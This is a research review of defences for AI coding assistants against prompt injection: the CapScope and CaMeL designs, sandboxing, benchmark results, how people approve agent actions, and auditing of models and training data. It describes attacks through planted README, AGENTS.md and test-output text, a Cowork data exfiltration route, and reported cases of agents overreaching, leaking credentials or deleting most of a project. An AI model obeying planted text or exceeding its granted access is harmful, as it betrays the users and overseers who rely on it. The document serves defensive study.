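Permission limits can hold when the model has been misled, as long as ordinary code enforces them and they cover every route to the forbidden action. If an assistant has no permission to write to a file, any attempt to do so fails, however persuasive the planted text was. In two recent experiments, such limits cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 4% or less. But they can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires, and some also block legitimate work.

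Defences that rely on a model to spot suspicious text or actions can fail when little looks suspicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt read like routine setup work but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside server, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections hold in this situation.

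### How CapScope assigns permissions

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, apply this idea to coding assistants. Their system, CapScope, is an addition to the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. It works in four steps:

1. Before the assistant opens any file, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the whole task will need.
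2. Ordinary code checks the prediction, converts it into a list of permissions and freezes it. This list is the ceiling for the task.
3. The main agent, called the orchestrator, passes parts of the work to sub-agents and requests permissions for each one. The harness grants only permissions that fall within the ceiling.
4. Whenever an agent requests a tool call, the harness checks that agent's own permissions. If none of them covers the call, the harness refuses it and tells the model.

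The order matters because planted text can influence only what happens after the assistant reads it. CapScope trusts the developer's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings. It treats everything from the repository or command output as untrusted, including the project's configuration files.

Bouras and colleagues call each permission a capability, the term Hardy used in 1988. They define it as a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a kind of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test of the details, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. A capability covers a tool call if the call is of kind *e* and passes *φ*. A sub-agent can receive (*e*, *φ′*) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) where *φ* accepts everything that *φ′* accepts. Permissions can therefore narrow but never widen as agents delegate work. Unlike in Hardy's design, the model never holds a capability.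 It names a file in plain text, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it.

Separate permissions help when one agent reads the hostile text and another does the sensitive work. In the CapScope paper's example, a sub-agent runs tests whose output contains a planted request to change a security key in the source code. If all the agents shared one policy, it would have to allow source code changes, because the repair requires them. Under CapScope, only the sub-agent that makes the repair can change source code, so the one that read the planted text can't carry out the request.

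### The 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted text in five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file (reusable instructions for the agent), a code comment, and the test output. They compared four ways of authorising actions and ran every combination of project, place and method three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per method.

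| Authorisation | Attack carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on the tools | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the attacks relied on ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file. Permissions written for the task worked better, but most of the improvement came with CapScope, which also gives each agent its own permissions.

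CapScope didn't make the model much harder to mislead. The model still requested the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. This is direct evidence that a permission limit can hold after the model has been misled.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, where 3 of 15 attempts (20%) succeeded. An attacker who could choose where to put the text would choose that file, so 20% may be a better guide to the risk than the overall rate of 4%. According to Bouras and colleagues, attacks succeed when a sub-agent's permissions are broader than its work requires, or when the planted text influences which permissions the sub-agent receives. In either case, the attack can succeed only if the action is within the permission ceiling.

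CapScope failed to complete seven repairs, compared with three when there were no permission limits. In two of the seven, the predicted ceiling left out a permission the repair needed. In two more, a sub-agent without write access found the right fix, but the orchestrator never passed it to a sub-agent with write access. The other three runs fixed the bug but reached the 15-minute time limit. Slow runs like these raised the mean time; the median was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from the model repeating requests the harness had already refused.

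The experiment used only one model, qwen3.5-flash, and one planted request per project, so the 75 runs with CapScope contain just five different attacks. All four methods faced the same attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how CapScope would hold up against an attacker who has studied it. Bouras and colleagues also warn that small repairs don't represent large rewrites or long tasks, where a prediction made at the start is more likely to leave something out.

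### The earlier designs

David C of the NCSC points to two designs from 2025. The first is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task without reading any untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its origin, and checks those labels against security policies before each tool call. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but can't send instructions back to the privileged model.

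*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. A program reads the calendar, has a model format the result, and sends it to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, because the program already contains the address, but it can change the text of the email.

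Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns for this:

| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted |
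| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which does all the reading of untrusted text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, so it can't influence the reply |

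"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" applies its patterns to ten applications, including a coding assistant. In the paper's safest design for the assistant, a quarantined model reads outside code and documentation and passes on only a strictly formatted list of functions. The assistant never receives explanations or examples in ordinary language. It would receive the name of a function in a date library, for example, but not the manual's warning about time zones. This format couldn't convey a bug report at all.

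Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents can't be made secure with current models, and recommend agents built for one application. That advice is hard to apply to coding assistants, which are useful largely because they can do many things.

CaMeL also suits coding less well than office work. Its privileged model has to write the program before any results come back, whereas a coding assistant usually decides what to do next from the last error message. Bouras and colleagues point out that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents, not coding. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *INFUSE* that AgentDojo, the main benchmark for such designs, offers separate tools for tasks such as email and banking, while a coding agent does nearly everything through the command line. It is much easier to write a policy for a tool that sends email than for one that can run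 any command.

### Work built on CaMeL

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal model of agents that covers CaMeL's design. It includes a "noninterference" theorem, a type of proof that untrusted data can't influence protected parts of a system. CaMeL checks policies only at each tool call. *CaMeLoT* adds static verification, which checks a plan before it runs.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined systems in which one agent gives work to others. They proved that, under mild assumptions, such a system can lose CaMeL's protection even if every agent uses CaMeL, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter enforces the separation.

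The test ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show any benefit for it. The results are encouraging for the design, but the attacks came from AgentDojo's office tasks, so they don't measure how well it would protect coding assistants.

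### Sandboxes and network limits

CapScope and CaMeL are research systems, but organisations can already use sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, comes from the company's AI Red Team. The team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- block network connections except to known, approved places;
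- block writing to files outside the project folder;
- block writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, even if the user approves.

NVIDIA recommends enforcing these limits in the operating system. A coding tool can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see or control what the resulting program does. The operating system can apply the same limits to every program in the sandbox, however it was started. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project, giving the agent only the credentials for its current task, and rebuilding the sandbox regularly so that secrets and old code don't accumulate. For stronger isolation, it recommends a virtual machine, because many sandboxes share the host computer's kernel, and a kernel flaw could expose the whole computer.

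This guidance draws on the team's experience and gives no success rates. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a later article, provides a little more evidence, from six months of assessments. Strict network limits forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. The limits did not protect secrets that the agent could read. Instructions in the prompt and a second model acting as a judge routinely failed, so NVIDIA recommends putting controls where the model can't influence them.

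Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that network limits depend on file limits, because without file limits a misled assistant could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The best measurements come from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran 2,500 trials on six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and switched one built-in protection on or off at a time. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. The table shows averages for the products that could run both with and without the protection. The percentages are shares of automatic checks, not of runs, and one run could include several checks.

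| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Work checks that passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |

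Each protection was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the table doesn't show that one is better than another. For example, the list of forbidden commands did very well here, but a similar list did nothing in the CapScope experiment. Such a list stops only the actions that someone thought to include.

Results also varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. With limits on file locations, attack success fell to zero in Codex and in gptme, an open-source assistant, but it didn't change in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code. A buyer therefore can't assume that protections with the same name cover the same actions in different products. Zhu and colleagues also found that some attacks succeeded because a restriction covered one way of performing an action but not another, and they advise providers to test for such gaps.

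### Misuse of what the task allows

Like Aletheia, CapScope can't detect misuse of access that the task requires. It would allow weaker code in the file that contains the bug, and it would stop the greeting only if the ceiling left out the README.

Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope limits which actions an agent can take but doesn't make every permitted action safe. It also doesn't keep data confidential, and a permitted test command will run whatever code the project contains. They suggest combining CapScope with a sandbox and with controls on where data can flow, such as CaMeL's labels. These additions help prevent data theft, but they don't stop an agent from writing bad code in a file it is allowed to edit, which tests or a reviewer would have to catch.

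Permissions can also be broader than they look. The network limits on Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because Cowork needs them to run. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use a malicious file to send a user's files through this permitted connection to someone else's account. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own credential, in addition to checking that the address is approved. It also now treats approving an address as approving every function available there, since an attacker could use any of them.

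### Limits that someone must write in advance

Somebody has to decide what access a task needs before the assistant starts, and the developer often doesn't know. If the request says only "fix the issue", CapScope has to predict the necessary files from their names, because the issue is untrusted. The assistant can't finish the repair if the prediction leaves out a file it needs, but allowing extra files leaves room for attacks.

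CapScope can ask the user to approve a missing permission. The researchers switched this option off in their experiment, so they couldn't measure how often users would be asked or how well they would judge the requests. User approval would probably have rescued the two repairs that failed because the ceiling was too narrow. Progent, another research system, lets a model propose changes to the policy during the task. According to Bouras and colleagues, it accepts tighter rules automatically but requires approval for looser ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result in which Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, again mostly in office tasks.

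Under NVIDIA's guidance, the organisation permanently blocks access to the most sensitive files, and no user can override this. The assistant can freely read and change the project, apart from configuration files. The organisation also allows a few specific exceptions that the work requires, and the assistant needs fresh approval each time for anything else. This policy is much easier to write than one that predicts what each task will need, but it gives every task broad access to the project.

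### The cost in usefulness

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented about a quarter of the work. Almost all of that loss was in steps that needed the network, such as downloading a package. Checks on local code were unaffected. Read-only mode halved the completed work, as expected for tasks that involve changing files. Some of the other protections barely reduced the completed work, and blocking an attack occasionally improved the result. For example, some reports failed their checks without protection because the attack had made the assistant copy secret keys into them.

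How much CaMeL reduces task success seems to depend on the model. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for the strongest two. They suggest that more capable models handle the restrictions better. The trend isn't perfectly regular, and a 13-point drop is still large for a company that bought an assistant to save time.

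Anthropic argues that strict limits can also make an assistant more useful, because it needs less supervision within them. In the company's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether developers finished more work, but having fewer prompts gives them a reason to leave the sandbox on.

Isolation also has practical drawbacks. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and users couldn't do anything if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, but the code the agent executes still runs inside it. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software had no visibility into the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

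An organisation can avoid much of the loss by choosing limits for each type of task. Fixing the date fault requires no network access apart from the connection to the model, so isolation would hinder it little. Updating the project's packages also requires access to the package registry (the server that distributes them), and a team could allow that connection alone. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure this compromise. Access to the registry would still let in packages written by strangers, so the team would have to check those separately.

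## Do people examine what they approve?

Many people approve an assistant's requests after little more than a glance, and some turn the requests off. This matters because official guidance relies on human approval where a mistake would do the most harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, such as a system reset, an outbound network connection or the deletion of critical records. Designers or operators decide which actions need approval, since a misled agent could decide that its own harmful action needed none. The agencies don't explain how to ensure that the person reads the request.

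### How people respond to prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and someone who studied every one might approve nearly as many.

An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

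The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repetition reduces attention, though testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

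Many developers avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in a language such as Python, which can perform almost any action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

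### What developers say they do

A developer can check an assistant's code carefully but still be careless about its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed current users of coding agents about both. They recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. The largest group they removed was 251 responses completed in less than 13 minutes, when the survey was meant to take 20 to 30. They also removed duplicates, responses that failed attention checks, and five submissions in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

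The survey listed seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% counts developers who often approved at least one kind of action without close review, so it includes someone who checked six kinds closely but usually approved internet access without doing so. For individual kinds of action, the share of all developers who often did this was lowest for reading sensitive files, at 21%, which is still high for access to secrets. It was highest for using the internet and connected tools, at 36%.

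Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported checking less than others did for six of the seven kinds of action.

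A single survey can't show the cause. Developers who give their agents more freedom may run into more trouble. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt, and 57% of respondents said they watch the output and step in when needed. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect that telling staff about incidents will make them read prompts more closely.

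The survey has other limits. The respondents volunteered and described their own habits from memory. Strict screening may have removed some honest answers and kept some false ones. Wu and colleagues didn't ask which commands people had approved in advance, and they point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They don't claim that their percentages apply to developers in general.

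A second study, from October, looked at how people decide. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

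Roughly three-quarters of people in this study looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Familiarity and deadlines had the opposite effect, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The README edit in the earlier example might get past people like these. It is a write request, but it arrives while the assistant is already editing the project, so it hardly looks unexpected.

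In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. They were different people in a different setting, but the result is a reason for some scepticism about self-reported attention.

### What a prompt leaves out

Reading a prompt carefully sometimes doesn't help, because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products.

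User review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script, but not the harmful code inside the script. Approval prompts in commercial products also usually show a raw command on a single line, according to a review of the field, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

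The users were rarely the only cause. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, and failures in the harness were a contributing cause in 218. In one case, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These public reports can't show how often approval fails, because users have little reason to post when a permission prompt prevents a disaster. They do show that the harm can be permanent. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully undo.

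### Reviewers of finished code

People also review the finished code before it joins the project, and this review was the last safeguard against the greeting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reviewers become less strict as they see more code from agents. The study followed 400 people who submitted 11,429 reviews of agents' proposed changes on GitHub over about seven months of 2025.

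Between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote less. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The change in approvals differed by product:

| Product | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
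|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero, so the rise is clear for Copilot and uncertain for the rest.

Rising approval could mean that reviewers have stopped looking, or that they have learned to trust code that deserves it. Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. The typical size of a proposed change stayed the same, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against steady product improvement as the main cause. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient about everything, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8%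 in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues' main evidence for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weak because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and people usually write less when they approve a change than when they object to it. The study did not directly measure the code's quality, and all four products received updates during the year. It shows that approval rises with experience but does not establish why. To find out, researchers would need to give reviewers changes with known faults and count how many they miss.

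### Fewer prompts

If repeated approval requests dull attention, asking less often should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

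| Who made the decisions | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

People did not decide more carefully when they saw fewer prompts. Those who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users still approved them 46% of the time. So a good automatic check may achieve little if it only prompts the user again.

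The study has limits for this purpose. The participants weren't developers, the whole session took about 11 minutes, and Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that set rules. A cut from 18 prompts to 11 is also small compared with the hundreds a developer might face.

The assistant can instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic says Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Users who approve a plan before the assistant opens an issue also can't tell from the plan what the issue will lead the assistant to do.

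YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, holds back all changes to files until the user accepts them in one final review. It asks immediately only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. The system also lets an agent inspect and undo the effects of its own commands. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents caught and reversed the damage in eight, leaving the user to reject it in the other three. These figures don't measure how many users would notice the remaining damage.

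### Prompts that state effects

Wu and colleagues recommend that a prompt show which files an action will touch and what it will change. Their survey offers some indirect support. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. A diff may help because it gives the reader something concrete to check, a hypothesis Wu and colleagues leave for others to test.

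Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested an automated approver in place of a person. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and records what it does. A separate approver receives a short report of these effects, then either keeps the changes or reverses them. On one benchmark, 6.7% of the outcomes were harmful, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. On another, where the harm was hidden inside the tools that a command calls, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. Reports of effects therefore help an approver that always reads them, but a tired developer may skip even a good report.

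Salerno and colleagues also propose that permission prompts show whether an action can be reversed, and let users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Neither proposal has been tested yet.

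### Approval only where it matters

The agencies in effect advise reserving approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. Wu and colleagues similarly propose letting routine actions go ahead, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some entirely. None of these studies tested whether developers examine approval prompts more carefully when the prompts are rare and important. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would, but Yan's results suggest that rarity may not be enough.

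The agencies' rule that operators choose which actions need approval has better support. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers give their agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. If each developer sets the limits, an agent's freedom will depend more on who is using it than on what it is doing. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on permissions.

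### Automatic screening

Automatic screening is already in wide use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Some other setups, including unattended runs, still start in manual mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as it was in March. The assistant can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, so the classifier would never judge the edit to the README. It does judge most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the requested actions but not the text the assistant has read, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly. It also doesn't receive the assistant's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer way, and the user has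 to decide only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In March, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

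Anthropic removed the option to approve data leaks in auto mode. Auto mode should never allow the assistant to send code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking "yes".

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. The experiment with the testers doesn't contradict this, because they were clicking through routine prompts. A developer who sets aside time for one important change may do much better, but none of these studies measured that.

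## How are the underlying models and their data audited?

Auditors mostly examine records about a model, because they can learn little about how it will behave from reading the model itself. The records cover where the model came from, whether its files have changed, and what the supplier discloses about the training data. Official guidance calls for all of these records, and for new tests when the model changes. None of the guidance provides a reliable way to find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

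### What a software audit misses

An auditor of ordinary software can read the source code and find, for example, the line that deletes a file. A language model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time, and nobody can read those as a programmer reads code. The closest thing to source code is the training data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from six agencies in four countries, warns that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the model's logic. But suppliers disclose little of their training data, so customers usually can't inspect it.

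Many coding assistants use a model hosted on the supplier's servers. The supplier can replace that model without changing anything on the customer's machines, so an audit of the installed software would not detect the change. The model named in the contract may also differ from the one that answers a request. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can fall back to an older model.

An organisation can avoid unannounced changes to a model by downloading it and running its own copy, but then it has to check the files. Some file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the model. This is a conventional malware problem, and formats that hold only weights remove much of it, but they don't protect against harmful behaviour the model learned in training.

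### Questions for the supplier

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March, together with agencies from seven other countries. The text, which appears in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, gives a key question for each risk. A buyer of a coding assistant could ask the supplier:

- Where does the training data come from, and how do you check its quality?
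- How do you ensure that nobody has tampered with the data or the model?
- How do you verify that a saved model is intact?
- How do you protect customers from poor security at your own suppliers?

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend putting security requirements into the contract early. These could include a right to audit, limits on using the customer's data for training, and a duty to report incidents.

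The NSA and its partners advise customers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that the training data and model are free from known compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for compromised data could truthfully sign it, because it covers only known compromises. The agencies also ask suppliers to describe how they filter their data and to provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works, which is more useful than the certificate. They accept that filtering data on the scale of the web is "a best-effort endeavor", so even a careful supplier can't promise clean data.

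### What goes into an AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models and datasets in a product as well as its software. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for one, consisting of 50 voluntary fields in seven groups. The groups cover the document itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

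One field is the model's hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Any change to the file produces a different code. If the bill's author can't access the file, or the version number is missing, the working group recommends writing "unknown". This is better than a blank because readers can tell that the author looked for the information and didn't find it.

This shortened example uses the G7 field names for an invented coding assistant with a hosted model.

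| Field | Example entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Customer's security team | Customer |
| SBOM timestamp | 1 December 2026, 10:00 UTC | Customer |
| System name and version | Example Assistant 4.2 | Customer |
| System components | Editor extension, command-line tool, main model, fallback model | Customer for the installed parts; only the supplier knows the rest |
| System data flow | Code and prompts go from the laptop to the supplier's servers | Customer as far as the supplier's servers; only the supplier knows the rest |
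| Model name and version | Example Code 7, October release | Customer, if the service reports it |
| Model hash value | Unknown | Supplier only |
| Model training properties | Link to the supplier's model card | Supplier only; the customer can copy what it publishes |
| Dataset provenance | "Public code and licensed data" | Supplier only; the customer can copy what it publishes |
| Dataset hash | Unknown | Supplier only |
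| Security controls | Sandbox on; supplier filters tool replies | Customer for its own settings; supplier for the rest |

The customer can describe what it uses and its own settings, but it knows almost nothing about the weights and data. If it ran a downloaded model instead, it could compute the model's hash, but it would still depend on the supplier for the dataset fields. Even an incomplete bill of materials helps the customer quickly find the teams that use a particular version of a model if the supplier announces a flaw in it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a bill of materials isn't sufficient by itself, and recommends connecting it to tools that track vulnerabilities.

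The working group also discussed a field for how much autonomy a system has, but left it out. An assistant that only suggests code could therefore have nearly the same bill of materials as one that runs commands. A buyer would have to learn the difference from a permission review.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations that buy software to request a bill of materials. The guidance applies to AI software and to software that runs as an online service.

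A pre-release draft of chapter 3 of OWASP's AISVS, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, makes a machine-readable bill of materials a level 1 requirement. It also requires a registry of every model file in use. The numbers and wording may differ in version 1.0.

### What a signature proves

Someone who replaces a model file on a download site may be able to replace the published hash too. A digital signature makes this much harder. The producer signs a list of the hashes of the model's files, called a manifest. The user then recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the producer's identity or certificate.

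OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has released a standard and a tool for signing models. NVIDIA uses the standard to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes Sigstore, a signing service that adds an entry to a transparency log for each signature, including the time of signing.

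A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer signed, as long as nobody has stolen the signer's key or taken over its account, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. If the training data was poisoned, the producer will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and every later signature check will succeed. NCSC-NZ and its partners make the same point about datasets, whose hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

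Signatures can also cover statements about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* lists three kinds: that nobody has modified the model, how and from what the producer developed it, and what properties it has, such as performance. Customers can automatically reject models that lack the statements they require. But a signature only proves who made a statement, so a signed claim about the training data can still be false.

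*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that claims about a model's data, code and security scans are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe. A customer could therefore receive a clean scan report with no proof that it concerns the model in use.

At level 1, the AISVS draft requires organisations to sign all model files and to reject unsigned or altered ones when loading them. A customer using a hosted assistant has no model files to check, so it can only ask for evidence that the supplier signs and checks them.

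### Tracing the training data

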